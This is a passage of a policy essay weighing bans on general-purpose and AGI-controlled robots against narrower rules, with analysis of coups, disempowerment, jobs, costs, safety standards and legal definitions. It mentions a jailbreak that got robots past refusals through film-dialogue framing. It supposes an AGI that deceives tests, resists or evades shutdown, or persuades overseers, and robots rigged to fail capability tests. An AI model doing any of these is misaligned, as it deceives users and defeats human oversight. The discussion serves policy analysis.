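All four assume AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons design and strategy. Forethought also points out that today's models can already learn to deceive their users, but only in basic ways that are easy to discover.

A sceptic could answer that a coup needs weapons more than versatile robots. Armed drones and driverless tanks are task-specific, and they might be enough to surround a parliament. Governments would also probably exempt their armies from any ban on general-purpose robots, and Vermeer and colleagues would allow such an exemption for armed AGI robots. A ban that covered only homes and workplaces would miss the robots a plotter would most want.

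However, holding on to power takes more than weapons. Citizens can resist a coup by refusing to run the trains, power stations and ministries, but Forethought warns that AI workers could make such strikes ineffective. Software might be enough to replace office workers, but replacing physical workers would take general-purpose robots or a great many kinds of narrow one. The same applies to police work, since a drone can follow a protester home but can't search the flat or handcuff the protester. Civilian general-purpose robots could therefore matter a good deal after a coup, even one carried out by task-specific machines.

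Governments could take less drastic measures than a ban. Forethought recommends that they buy military AI from several suppliers, check it for secret loyalties and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. It thinks countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them starts now. Engineers might build robots that refuse illegal orders more reliably than frightened conscripts. But the engineers would have to decide what a robot should do when courts and presidents disagree about the law, and commanders may not trust a machine to judge their orders.

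This is a strong argument for keeping AGI-based robots out of armies and police forces, or at least out of any one person's control, but a weak one for banning household robots without AGI. A ban on AGI itself would go further, because a leader could also use AGI without robots for propaganda, surveillance and political strategy.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without a coup or a rebellious AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also just by being necessary. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending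 makes up about 70% of the economy.

If AI did the work, much of this influence would weaken at once. Workers would have less money and their strikes would achieve little. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to keep voters content. Binder compares this to countries whose rulers get their income from oil and can ignore their people. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would drive the change, since companies that kept humans in charge would fall behind. People would also have less reason to learn skills that AI was about to take over, which would make them easier to replace.

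Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, people stay rich, perhaps through government payments, but AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. In the more severe one, AI outcompetes people for land, energy and raw materials, until many can't afford necessities even though the economy looks rich by standard measures.

The evidence for this is mostly indirect, because no society has managed without human labour. There are counterexamples to the idea that people have power only while they are useful. Retired people do little paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and governments are wary of cutting their pensions. Norway remains a democracy despite its oil wealth. These cases suggest that good institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, but they are only partial tests, since both retired people and the Norwegian state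 still rely on a large working population.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume technological progress will continue without interruption while people lose their influence. This assumption is open to doubt, because tens of millions of newly unemployed people would still have votes and could demand a halt long before they became powerless. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to sway policy and public opinion, which would make a halt harder. That may happen, but the outcome would then depend on a political contest, which people would enter with most of their present rights.

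AGI without robots would cause much of this, since it would take over office work and decisions. But society would still need electricians, nurses and builders, who could strike. General-purpose robots would remove these workers' remaining influence, so the full argument depends on both AGI and general-purpose robots.

Alt and colleagues give a reason to worry about the robots even without AGI. People who automate a job tend to forget how to do it, and they redesign the space around the machines, as they have in some warehouses and ports. Such changes are hard to undo, as planners have found in cities built for cars. This is a reason to be cautious about how quickly general-purpose robots spread, but not clearly a reason to ban them, since cars are task-specific machines and people still built cities around them.

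### The physical work that remains

Task-specific robots have already taken over many factory jobs, and *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey et al., 2025) cites research showing that robots can reduce employment. But these robots usually leave some work for people, such as bringing parts, clearing jams and climbing poles. Workers who lose their jobs can also move to jobs that machines can't do, which is how most people have kept working through two centuries of automation.

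General-purpose robots could take over the tasks that task-specific robots don't do, and then the new jobs that workers move into. Perlo and colleagues expect robots to spread well beyond assembly lines, to work such as guiding tourists or teaching in classrooms, and think that robots with AGI could automate all physical labour. They also expect more inequality. A wealthy businesswoman could buy a fleet of humanoids, while people without capital would have to rent theirs. Alt and colleagues fear that the remaining human jobs would be insecure and consist of the tasks machines leave undone, as in some warehouses today.

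General-purpose robots have so far displaced few people, if any. Even Cotra, who expects rapid progress, says the humanoids now in production are not very useful. Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Forethought cites a rough 2025 estimate that a humanoid costs about $18 an hour to own and run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. But a robot working at a quarter of a person's speed would need four hours to do what a person does in one, at a cost of $72. At $1 an hour, the same work would cost $4, so falling prices could quickly make robots competitive with people even if the robots improved slowly. For now, Lee expects humans and robots to complement each other in most tasks.

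Binder thinks more people might work in factories in the short run, while companies rush to make the first large generation of robots.

The positions of unions and employers are clearest in industries that have already begun to automate. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the American East and Gulf Coasts, went on strike for three days in October 2024 over pay and automation. The port employers wanted room to modernise their terminals. The dockworkers bargained for a contract, ratified in February 2025, that raised wages by about 62% over six years and included protections against automation. The dispute was mainly about cranes and other port machinery, which are task-specific, so a ban on general-purpose robots would not have covered them.

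Employers can also point to shrinking workforces, and a ban would be hard to justify to a farmer who can't find anyone to pick fruit. Perlo and colleagues, who focus mostly on risks, accept that robots could fill important jobs in farming and manufacturing as working-age populations decline.

The most obvious alternative to a ban is to let robots do the work and tax their owners to support the people who lose their jobs. If that succeeded, losing a job to a robot would do much less harm, though people also value work for reasons other than money. Kulveit and colleagues would question whether the payments would last, because the people who depended on them would have lost much of their power to defend them. On that view, losing work is most dangerous when it leads to a loss of political power.

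The argument from work depends less on AGI than the others in this section. A robot with a much more reliable version of π0.7 could replace cleaners, warehouse staff and kitchen workers without matching a human at law or mathematics. The argument therefore supports limits on general-purpose robots whether or not they have AGI. But it is a stronger argument for slowing their adoption than for banning them, because the harm depends largely on how fast jobs disappear and who gets the profits.

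### Whether the machines could have moral claims

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues for a prohibition on different grounds. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he proposes a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He worries that conscious machines might suffer, and that people could copy them in enormous numbers before anyone understood the consequences. His proposal targets consciousness rather than general ability, and a system could have either without the other. Giving an AI a robot body would not obviously make it conscious, although some theories tie consciousness to having a body. The argument therefore supports a ban on certain kinds of AI research, whether or not the result goes into a robot. Uncertainty about robots' moral status could also threaten human control. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's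 stories, people train robots to argue for their own sentience, and some countries grant them legal rights. The robots then become the majority of voters and consumers, and people starve as solar panels replace farmland. Like their other stories, this one is not evidence, but it suggests that even people who doubt that machines can suffer have a reason to avoid building robots that plead convincingly for rights.

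## What a ban would cost and whether narrower rules would do

General-purpose robots do very little useful work so far, so a ban would mostly deprive people of things the robots might do later. That loss is hard to measure. The best figures describe the problems such robots might help with, but don't show how much of that help task-specific robots could provide instead. Industry forecasts are even less useful. *Responsible Humanoids* (Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues, 2026) mentions an estimate that humanoids represent a $5 trillion market. Figures like this tend to come from banks and companies that profit from investment in robots. They also measure sales, so an unused robot counts as much as one that helps its owner get out of bed.

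A ban on AGI-based robots alone would probably give up fewer benefits than a wider ban, because controllers like π0.7 would remain legal and might eventually handle most household and factory jobs. The difference depends on whether reliable physical work requires AGI. If a robot can't safely cook for a frail person without something close to human understanding, a ban on AGI controllers would give up many of the same benefits as a wider ban.

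### Care, dangerous work and labour shortages

Japan's health ministry estimated in 2024 that the country would need about 2.72 million care workers in fiscal year 2040, about 570,000 more than it had in 2022. If machines saved each worker a tenth of their working time, Japan would need about 272,000 fewer workers, which is nearly half the gap. Task-specific machines such as hoists, tray carriers and fall detectors could provide part of this saving.

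Disabled people who live alone would probably lose the most from a ban. Someone who can't use their hands may need help to pick up a dropped phone, open a parcel, take a pan off the hob and scratch an itch in one morning, and no company will sell a separate machine for each task. Lemaignan and colleagues, however, cite evidence that some older people who live alone find companion robots unhelpful and undignified. They also worry that replacing carers with humanoids would devalue care as a human vocation. These concerns are a good reason to let people refuse a robot, but they do less to justify stopping others from having one.

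It is unclear how much a ban on general-purpose robots would hinder efforts to make dangerous work safer. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 5,283 deaths from injuries at work in 2023, more than a third of them in transport incidents. Self-driving vehicles, which are fairly task-specific, seem more likely than humanoids to prevent those deaths. General-purpose robots might do more for people who work on roofs or inside tanks, where each job is a little different.

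Disasters also involve unpredictable mixtures of tasks. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, operators sent in PackBots, small tracked robots that soldiers used for bomb disposal, to take pictures and measure radiation where people couldn't safely go. The American military research agency DARPA then held a competition in which robots had to drive a vehicle, open a door and turn a valve. The winner in 2015, from the South Korean institute KAIST, could kneel and roll on wheels at its knees, while several two-legged rivals fell over. Emergency services would need only a few thousand capable robots, so a ban could exempt those robots and keep most of the benefit of using them in disasters.

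*Robots at Work* (2018), by the economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, is the best-known academic estimate of what robots add to output. It estimates that industrial robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, raising productivity by about 5% over the fourteen years. Nearly all of those robots did fixed jobs in factories, and a ban on general-purpose robots would still allow them. The estimate suggests that robots able to work in the rest of the economy might be worth a great deal, but it can't show that they would have to be general-purpose.

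A country that banned general-purpose robots on its own would also give up a place in an industry that other governments are subsidising. South Korea announced an investment of 1 trillion won (about $710 million) in humanoids in 2025, according to Lemaignan and colleagues. Vermeer and colleagues worry about American dependence on Chinese robots. That dependence could get worse if the United States alone banned production and later lifted the ban.

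### Several specialised machines or one general one

Lemaignan and colleagues, whose lead author works at the Spanish robot maker PAL Robotics, doubt that humanoids are the right way to get these benefits. They find few real uses for humanoids so far, and describe Agility Robotics as one of the only companies with a specific job for its humanoid, which is handling bins. Walking on two legs is much less efficient than using wheels or a fixed base, because staying upright takes constant control and a lot of power. Most humanoids are also hard to repair because their makers restrict access to spare parts and maintenance tools.

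Most of this criticism is about the robots' shape. The wheeled, two-armed robots that run π0.5 are general-purpose but don't have to balance on legs. The shortage of proven uses is a more serious problem, and it affects general-purpose robots of every shape.

The makers reply that one machine for many jobs is cheaper than a machine for each, and that a human-shaped one fits into workplaces built for people. Agility Robotics' *Industrial Humanoid Policy* claims that humanoids could improve the nature of labour for millions, though the company has a commercial interest in that claim. The argument about cost is still reasonable, and a small example shows when it holds.

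Suppose a hotel wants robots for four jobs: cleaning floors, carrying laundry, washing dishes and stocking shelves. A specialised machine for each job costs $6,000 a year, including purchase, repairs and electricity. A general-purpose robot costs $15,000 a year and can do all four jobs, but takes twice as long as the specialised machine on each. Any robot can work up to 16 hours a day.

| | Light use: each job takes a specialised machine 1 hour a day | Heavy use: each job takes a specialised machine 8 hours a day |
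|---|---|---|
| Specialised machines needed | 4 | 4 |
| Their yearly cost | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Hours of work for general robots | 4 × 1 × 2 = 8 a day | 4 × 8 × 2 = 64 a day |
| General robots needed | 1 | 4 |
| Their yearly cost | $15,000 | $60,000 |

The general robot is cheaper when use is light and the specialised machines spend most of the day idle. On these numbers, the specialised machines become cheaper once each job takes them more than two hours a day, because the general robot is slower and the hotel then needs a second one.

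All the figures are invented, and the comparison depends heavily on the price of the general robot. If mass production cut it to $5,000 a year, four general robots would cost $20,000 and the makers would be right at both levels of use. Prices are falling. A humanoid might have cost millions of dollars a decade ago, and Lemaignan and colleagues note that the Chinese company Unitree now sells its G1 for $16,000. But the G1 can't yet do the hotel's four jobs, so its price is a poor guide to what a robot that could do them would cost.

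Homes, small businesses and small farms would therefore lose the most from a ban, because they have many jobs that each take a few minutes. Large factories and warehouses could mostly manage with specialised machines. But homes are also among the hardest places to make a general-purpose robot safe.

### Robots that can do less

Vermeer and colleagues would mostly rather limit what robots can do than ban them. Their main design rule is least functionality, a principle from cybersecurity that a machine should have only the hardware and software its task needs. A robot that doesn't handle objects would have no arms, and a mopping robot would have only the sensors and computing power it needs to mop. A regulator would ask makers to explain why they wanted to add an ability.

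This reduces the harm from hijacking and spying, because an intruder gets control of a weaker machine. It helps much less when a robot needs a dangerous ability to do its job. For example, a robot that lifts patients has to be strong enough to injure them.

Least functionality also suits general-purpose robots poorly. If regulators apply it strictly, it comes close to a ban, since nobody can work out the minimum hardware for tasks the owner hasn't thought of yet. If they apply it loosely, a maker can call the task "housework" and justify two arms, four cameras and a powerful computer. The rule would be more useful against AGI-based robots, because a maker would have to show that no weaker controller could do the job, which would be difficult for most single jobs.

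Limits on speed, reach and force address accidental blows. The energy of a moving robot rises with the square of its speed, so a 60-kilogram humanoid that walks at 1 metre per second has

½ × 60 × 1² = 30 joules,

compared with about 1,500 at Lightning's racing pace. But a speed limit doesn't prevent a fall, which still releases about 470 joules. A wide base on wheels would do more. Slow, weak robots can also do harm in ways that take little strength, such as turning on a gas tap or putting the wrong pills in a cup. It is also better to build the limits into the motors and gears where possible, so that a hijacker can't remove them.

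### Updates by wire, restricted zones and remote shutdown

Other measures in the RAND paper would make robots harder to take over. One would allow software updates only while a robot is at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station, so an attacker couldn't install a new controller over the air while the robot was working. The manufacturer would remain a weak point, since a malicious update that got into its systems could reach most of its robots overnight through their chargers. The rule also wouldn't have helped in the DJI case, because Azdoufal got into thousands of vacuums without changing their software.

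Vermeer and colleagues also suggest prohibiting wireless reception except from authorised sources, with an encrypted channel through which a human can take control. This would suit a mopping robot, whose small controller fits on board. The rule is harder to meet for a robot that runs π0.7, because the model needs chips that a household machine would have trouble carrying. Letting the robot use a remote model would give attackers a possible way in, but forbidding it would force the maker to put a powerful computer inside the robot, which the least-functionality rule is meant to discourage. A capable general-purpose robot probably could not satisfy both rules with current hardware.

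Restricted zones would protect particular places. Radio transmitters at a refinery, for example, would signal robots to keep away, and every mobile robot would need a receiver. Robots could also have to broadcast their location and status. The United States already requires drones to broadcast their identity, location and altitude, according to Perlo and colleagues. Zones could make an attack like the imagined attack on the Los Angeles ports much harder. Zones wouldn't protect a person whose own robot attacks them at home, and a hijacked robot could ignore the signal unless the receiver can stop the motors directly.

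Remote shutdown is probably the most valuable measure against a mass hijacking. Shutting down safely is more complicated than cutting the power, particularly for a drone in the air. Vermeer and colleagues want a malfunctioning robot to avoid people first, then critical infrastructure, and then go somewhere it can wait for repair. If an attacker took over 7,000 robots and the shutdown worked on 99% of them,

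7,000 × 0.01 = 70

would still be active, which the police could probably deal with.

The attacker could still do damage before anyone noticed, and the shutdown channel would also be a target. In a hospital that depended on robots, an attacker could hurt patients just by stopping all the robots at once. If an AGI resisted human control, shutdown would work only if the AGI couldn't disable the receivers or persuade the people in charge not to order a shutdown.

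### Safety that does not rely on the AI model

Barez argues that a robot shouldn't depend on its AI model to judge whether a movement is safe. In his own tests, robots refused plainly violent commands, but he and his colleagues got past the refusals by presenting a request as dialogue for a film. He proposes zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake that works when the AI fails. Lemaignan and colleagues similarly want safeguards that check a learned controller while it runs, because more training data makes unsafe actions rarer but can't rule them out.

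The size of a protective zone depends on how quickly the robot can stop. Suppose that an arm moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. It takes 0.3 seconds to stop and travels 0.2 metres. A person who walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 0.48 metres in that time, so the zone has to extend about

0.2 + 0.48 ≈ 0.7 metres

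from the person. That would be fine in a warehouse. But a robot that helps someone get dressed has to work inside the zone, so the people who could gain most from a general-purpose robot would get the least protection from this rule. For them, the robot would need weak motors and soft surfaces as well.

These layers reduce the harm from misunderstood instructions, trickery and some kinds of hijacking, and they work whether or not the controller is AGI. They don't prevent harm done without hitting anyone, such as serving a cup of drain cleaner, because a brake can't detect what is in the cup.

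### Liability, licensing and the proposals of Perlo and colleagues

If an AI-controlled robot injures someone, the fault might lie with the owner who gave the instruction, the company that built the body or the company that trained the model. Barez points out that product liability law has not had to settle such cases. He expects companies to put speed ahead of safety until regulators decide who pays. Perlo and colleagues suggest borrowing from Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which an "Authorised Self-Driving Entity", usually the manufacturer or fleet operator, is legally responsible while a car drives itself.

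Clear liability would encourage companies to prevent ordinary accidents, including kinds that no regulator had foreseen, but it works less well for disasters. A company worth $1 billion can't pay for $50 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to guard against the other $49 billion unless the law requires insurance. Liability also wouldn't deter a hostile government, or a leader who expected to control the courts after a coup. Perlo and colleagues also warn that relying too heavily on product liability could discourage companies from building useful robots.

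Licensing by context would allow a robot in some places and for some jobs but not others. Vermeer and colleagues would impose few rules on specialised robots in ordinary settings and stricter ones as robots became more capable or worked in more sensitive places. They liken the necessary institutions to the US Federal Aviation Administration. A licence could let a general-purpose robot clean hotel rooms but keep it out of a nursery. If mass-produced, the robot might still cost the hotel less than a specialised machine. But because it would keep its latent capability, licensing would protect much better against careless owners than against hijackers.

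Perlo and colleagues give the fullest proposal for certification. Before selling a robot for public use, makers would have to pass safety evaluations. They would also publish a "model card" describing how they trained the robot's AI, how it performed on safety tests and where they designed it to operate. Governments could then make it illegal to use the robot anywhere else. The tests would depend on the risk, so a children's toy and a driverless limousine would face different ones. A stricter version would allow only robots whose makers had provided quantitative proof of safety. However, few suitable tests exist, and Perlo and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect laboratories that now check materials and locking mechanisms to evaluate robots with AI.

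Besides certification and clearer liability, they recommend three other measures. They want governments to fund more research on robot safety, including tests of robots in groups. They want industry standards to require a "black box" that records what a robot sensed in the minutes before an accident, although they admit the recordings would create a privacy risk. They also want governments to plan for job losses through assistance programmes and perhaps a basic income or guaranteed access to AI and robots. Officials would have to decide, for instance, what proof people need to show that they lost their job to a robot.

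None of the five recommendations is a general ban, but Perlo and colleagues suggest considering whether AI-controlled robots should be barred entirely from some areas of life. They also ask whether such robots should be allowed to build others, but leave the question open.

### Safety standards

Most of the detailed rules for robots are voluntary standards. ISO 10218:2025, the main one for industrial robots, covers risk assessment, safety functions and stopping. According to BSI, the British standards body, it doesn't address the risks of robots that move around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks covers movement but excludes machines that have to balance, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial settings. As a result, none of the three fully covers a humanoid robot in a factory.

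ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is working on a standard to fill that gap. ISO 25785-1, still a committee draft, will cover industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that stay upright only because a controller keeps balancing them. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*, a notice from the German standards body, lists what the standard leaves out, including nuclear sites, underground work, explosive or corrosive surroundings, extreme climates and loads such as molten metal. So even once published, the standard won't cover much of the dangerous work that people cite as a reason to build humanoids.

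For home and service robots, ISO is close to approving a new version of ISO 13482 that includes conditions for physical contact with people. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee objects that the new version sets no limits and offers no testing methods or means of enforcement. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* adds that existing standards overlook untrained users and robots' emotional influence on people. That is a bigger gap for general-purpose robots than for welding arms, which rarely work with anyone untrained.

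### The European rules

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), will replace its main law on machines from 20 January 2027. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, and Murphy's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* (2026) both give this date.

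The regulation defines machinery as linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined "for a specific application". This describes a welding arm better than a robot that both folds laundry and peels carrots, though a maker could presumably list many applications. Perlo and colleagues also quote a rule against actions beyond a machine's "defined task and movement space". Inspectors could check whether a mopping robot complies. The rule's effect on a general-purpose robot depends on whether they accept "tidy the house" as a defined task.

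Some of the safety requirements would be hard for a two-legged robot to meet. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, but a humanoid that loses power falls over. If the power or the network connection fails, the machine must not drop what it is holding, such as a pan of hot soup. A maker may use a stop that keeps the motors powered, as long as the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state. That could help a humanoid stay on its feet after a stop command, but not after its battery fails.

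The regulation also covers changes made after sale. A physical or digital change counts as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain extra protective measures. If a company plans from the start to teach its robots new jobs through updates, those updates may therefore not count as substantial modifications.

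The regulation excludes weapons, machines specially designed for the military or police, and most road vehicles. It also excludes household appliances that other European laws on electrical or radio equipment cover. Robot vacuums probably fall under this exclusion, and the maker of a humanoid for housework might try to claim it too.

The regulation also has rules against tampering with a machine's software, which are directly relevant to hijacking. Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation* reports that in late 2025 several industry associations asked to delay these rules to match the timetable of a separate cybersecurity law.

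The European AI Act used to add a second set of requirements for machines with high-risk AI, such as a vision system that has to detect people. In July 2026 the European Union changed this through the Digital Omnibus on AI, and most of the Act's requirements will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that how well this works will depend on what the Commission writes.

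DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) claims that the change will save a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in its first year. DIGITALEUROPE is a trade association for technology companies, so it has an interest in a high figure. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change because AI increasingly does the work of mechanical guards and a failure can kill someone. Medical devices remain under both sets of rules, so a care robot classed as a medical device could face more checks than a humanoid in a factory.

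Neither European law treats a robot differently because it is general-purpose, and neither sets a special rule for AGI in a robot's controller.

### Where only a ban would serve

For most physical harms, some combination of these measures looks better than a ban. They would cost less, and many of them would also make task-specific robots and cars safer. No one has yet applied any of them to a large fleet of general-purpose robots, so this is a judgement about what they could do if companies and regulators applied them well.

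Narrower rules might catch a careless AGI that works against people, but a patient one could behave well in every test, obey every shutdown order and keep its licence until it no longer needed human help. Because a software update could undo a ban on AGI controllers, reliable protection would also require limiting the number of general-purpose bodies. Someone who thinks such an AGI is very unlikely has much less reason to support either measure.

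| Harm | Weakest measure that might be enough | Is a ban needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Spying through a robot's sensors | Ordinary security and least functionality | Only in places such as military command centres |
| Falls and blows | Stable bodies and limits on speed and force | No |
| Harmful or misunderstood instructions | Safety layers outside the AI model, and licensing by context | Only for the riskiest jobs |
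| Hijacking of a few robots | Authorised connections and updates by wire | No |
| Hijacking of thousands of robots | Independent remote shutdown and restricted zones | Perhaps for strong, dexterous robots near vulnerable sites |
| Attacks with armed civilian robots | A ban on arming them | Yes, on the weapons, whether or not the robot is general |
| Rapid job losses | Slower adoption, assistance and taxes on owners | No |
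| A coup with robot soldiers or police | Several suppliers and divided control | Yes, on AGI-based forces under one person's control |
| Gradual loss of political influence | Stronger political rights and shared ownership | Perhaps on AGI; a ban on robots alone would leave much of the problem |
| Robots that build robots faster than people can control | Human approval for each new automated factory | Yes, on AGI in those factories, if approval can't keep up |
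| An AGI that no longer needs people | A cap on general-purpose bodies | Yes, on AGI-based robots, and on general-purpose bodies too if a cap won't hold |

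## How to define the robots to be banned

Even a limited ban, such as one that keeps strong general-purpose robots away from refineries, has to define the machines it covers clearly enough for inspectors to identify them. "A robot that can do many unlike tasks" is too vague for a legal definition, because a maker will argue in court that folding towels, folding shirts and making beds are all one task. A drafter could define the robots more precisely by what the maker says they are for, whether a new task requires a redesign, what a regulator has approved them to do, how many tasks they can do in a test, or what they could do with different software.

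All five tests are for general-purpose robots, and none of them shows whether an AGI controls the robot. A robot vacuum directed by a remote AGI would count as narrow under all five, so a ban on AGI-based robots needs a separate test of the controller.

### The maker's stated purpose

In both the European Union and the United States, whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on the use its maker intends, which officials look for in labels, instructions and advertising. A robot regulator could classify robots from the same kinds of document without needing a laboratory, and most decisions would be quick.

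A maker can evade this test by stating a narrower purpose than the robot can serve. Some companies sell sleep trackers and similar gadgets for "wellness", which helps them avoid the rules for medical devices. A humanoid maker could likewise print "for moving boxes" on the packaging and leave owners to learn about other uses from online videos. Officials could consider the circumstances as well as the label, and a box-moving robot that sells mostly to private homes would look suspicious. But they would then have to prove what the company really intended. A bare mechanical arm sold to hobbyists may have no stated purpose.

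### Whether a new task needs a redesign

Yampolskiy has suggested a test based on the machine itself. He calls a system domain-specific if nobody can switch it to another domain without redesigning it. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can't sort mail, and Watson, the IBM system that won a television quiz, can't drive a car. An average person, by contrast, can work as a cook, driver or babysitter, perhaps after some teaching but without redesign.

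To apply this to a robot, an inspector would choose a job the robot doesn't already do, ask the maker to get the robot to do it, and record what the maker had to change. A new motor is clearly a redesign and a spoken request clearly isn't, but many changes in modern robotics fall between the two. π0.7's developers coached it through a job in words, which looked like teaching. They also used the coaching to train a planner, which changed the numbers in a neural network, and a lawyer could call that either teaching or redesign.

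Makers would choose whichever definition of a redesign kept their robots legal. A company could sell every new skill as a separate download and say that each one redesigns the robot. The law could set a minimum amount of effort for a redesign, such as 40 hours of skilled work, but AI coding tools are reducing the effort that changes require. If a change that took a team a month in 2023 takes one person an afternoon in 2027, the law could reclassify a robot from narrow to general even though the robot itself hasn't changed.

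### The approved operational domain

The standard terms for driving automation come from SAE International, an association of engineers. Its standard requires a maker to specify the conditions in which an automated car is designed to drive itself, such as road types, speeds, weather and times of day. A Level 4 car needs no human driver but works only within those limits. A Level 5 car could drive wherever a person could. A robot law could similarly treat a robot as general-purpose if its approval sets no real limit on its tasks.

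A regulator needs a written list of the places, conditions and tasks approved for a robot, and a way to check that the robot keeps to it. Places are fairly easy to check, because a robot taxi's position shows whether it has left its approved city. Tasks are harder to check, because a log showing that a robot spent an hour in the kitchen doesn't show whether it was drying plates or reading the owner's letters. The log would need to include video to show that.

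The simplest way to get around the test is to word the list of tasks broadly, for example as "household assistance". Even a precise list only covers what the robot is allowed to do, and the robot may be able to do much more. This matters less with a taxi company that runs its own cars and could lose its licence than with a private owner, who has little to lose by removing a software lock at home.

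### Measured breadth of tasks

Inspectors could instead give the robot a long list of tasks and count how many it can do. One possible measure of breadth, offered here purely as an illustration, is

B = (reference tasks done with reliability of at least r, without new hardware or retraining) ÷ N,

where N is the number of tasks on the list. Suppose that N is 200, r is 90%, and the law bans any robot whose breadth exceeds 20%, or 40 tasks. A company sells a robot with 30 tasks available and the rest locked. Its breadth is 30 ÷ 200 = 15%, so it passes. An update later brings the number of available tasks to 90, which makes the breadth 90 ÷ 200 = 45%. The robot is now far over the limit, although its body is the same. Regulators would therefore have to repeat the test after any update that might add tasks.

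The testing takes a lot of work. An inspector needs about 30 tries without a failure to be 95% confident that a robot succeeds at a task more than 90% of the time, by the rule of thumb for failure rates. For 200 tasks that makes 6,000 tries, which at ten minutes each take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of testing day and night. A large company could do this once a year, but not for weekly updates.

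The choice of r, the success rate at which a task counts, can matter more than the 20% limit. π0.7 succeeded at unfamiliar tasks 60–80% of the time, so few of them would count at r = 90%, but most would at r = 60%. A high r suits a law about useful household appliances, but a law about hijacking needs a lower one because an attacker with thousands of robots can tolerate many failures.

The task list also needs care, because similar tasks can inflate a robot's score. If 50 of the 200 tasks are versions of picking something up and putting it down, an arm that only sorts parcels could score 25% and end up banned. If the drafters group the tasks into 20 families and count families, the same arm scores 1 ÷ 20 = 5%. People would disagree about how to group the tasks, but they could at least debate it in public before any company had a product at stake.

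Makers would also want their robots to score low, which is unusual for a product test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution during it. A robot could similarly be programmed to recognise a test kitchen and fail the tasks there. Inspectors could keep the tasks secret and test in ordinary homes, but a low score would still show only that the robot hadn't done the tasks for them, and someone who gave it better instructions might get it to do more.

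A deeper problem with counting tasks is that it ignores a robot's ability to learn new ones. Suppose one robot does 150 of the 200 tasks and can't learn any more, while another does only 5 but can learn almost any task from an hour of demonstration. The first scores 75% and the second 2.5%, although the second could soon overtake the first. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that standard definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence in a similar way. The formula measures competence, and Yampolskiy's test comes closer to measuring the ability to learn. If the law uses only the formula, it should at least give inspectors a fixed amount of time to teach the robot before they count the tasks it can do.

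### Latent capability

A test of latent capability has a precedent in American gun law, which counts a weapon as a machine gun if someone could readily restore it to automatic fire, even if it doesn't fire that way now.

An inspector would record how many joints the robot has, what its hands can hold, how much it can lift, how fast its onboard computer is, how good its network connection is and who can install software on it. The inspector could measure much of this with ordinary instruments. The FCC's definition of an advanced robotic device, quoted in full in Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*, also depends largely on physical features. Even so, K&L Gates notes that the FCC confirmed only in supplementary guidance that the listing covers robot vacuums and lawn mowers.

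Inspectors can't tell from specifications alone how many tasks a body could do. They would have to connect the best available controller and measure the robot's breadth again. The robot with 30 unlocked tasks would probably have scored at least 45% on such a test before the company sold one.

A definition has to count onboard computing power and the network connection together, because a weak chip hardly limits a robot that can use a data centre. A maker could also sell the powerful computer separately, as a box for the living room. Or it could sell the body with an empty socket at the wrist and let another company supply the hand.

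This test would catch many robots that do only one job, because a versatile body is often convenient even then. Makers would ask regulators to count software locks as limits, but owners have been removing such locks from phones for years, so a regulator should give much more weight to physical limits. A robot that grips boxes between two flat pads can't turn on a gas tap, whatever software it runs.

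### Six machines and five tests

The table below applies each test as if it were the only test in the law, with a breadth limit of 20%. The breadth figures are guesses, because nobody has drawn up the list of 200 tasks. Latent capability means what the machine could do with the best current controller and the tools it already has.

| Machine | Stated purpose | Redesign for a new task | Approved domain | Breadth | Latent capability |
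|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | Legal | Legal | Legal | Legal: about 1% | Legal |
| Fixed welding arm | Legal | Legal: needs a new tool and program | Legal | Legal: about 1% | Legal with a torch; unclear with a gripper |
| Driverless taxi | Legal | Legal | Legal: a whole city, but one task | Legal: about 1% | Legal: it can still only drive |
| Surgical robot | Legal | Unclear: the surgeon switches tasks | Legal | Legal: close to 0% without a surgeon | Unclear: skilled arms with a short reach |
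| Humanoid limited to moving boxes | Legal | Unclear: removing the limit may not be a redesign | Legal | Legal: about 2% | Banned |
| Simple arm directed by a remote general model | Unclear: may have no stated purpose | Banned | Banned: no fixed list of tasks | Unclear: about 20% | Unclear: about 20% |

The driverless taxi could do more damage in a collision than anything else in the table, but all five tests allow it because they measure generality rather than force.

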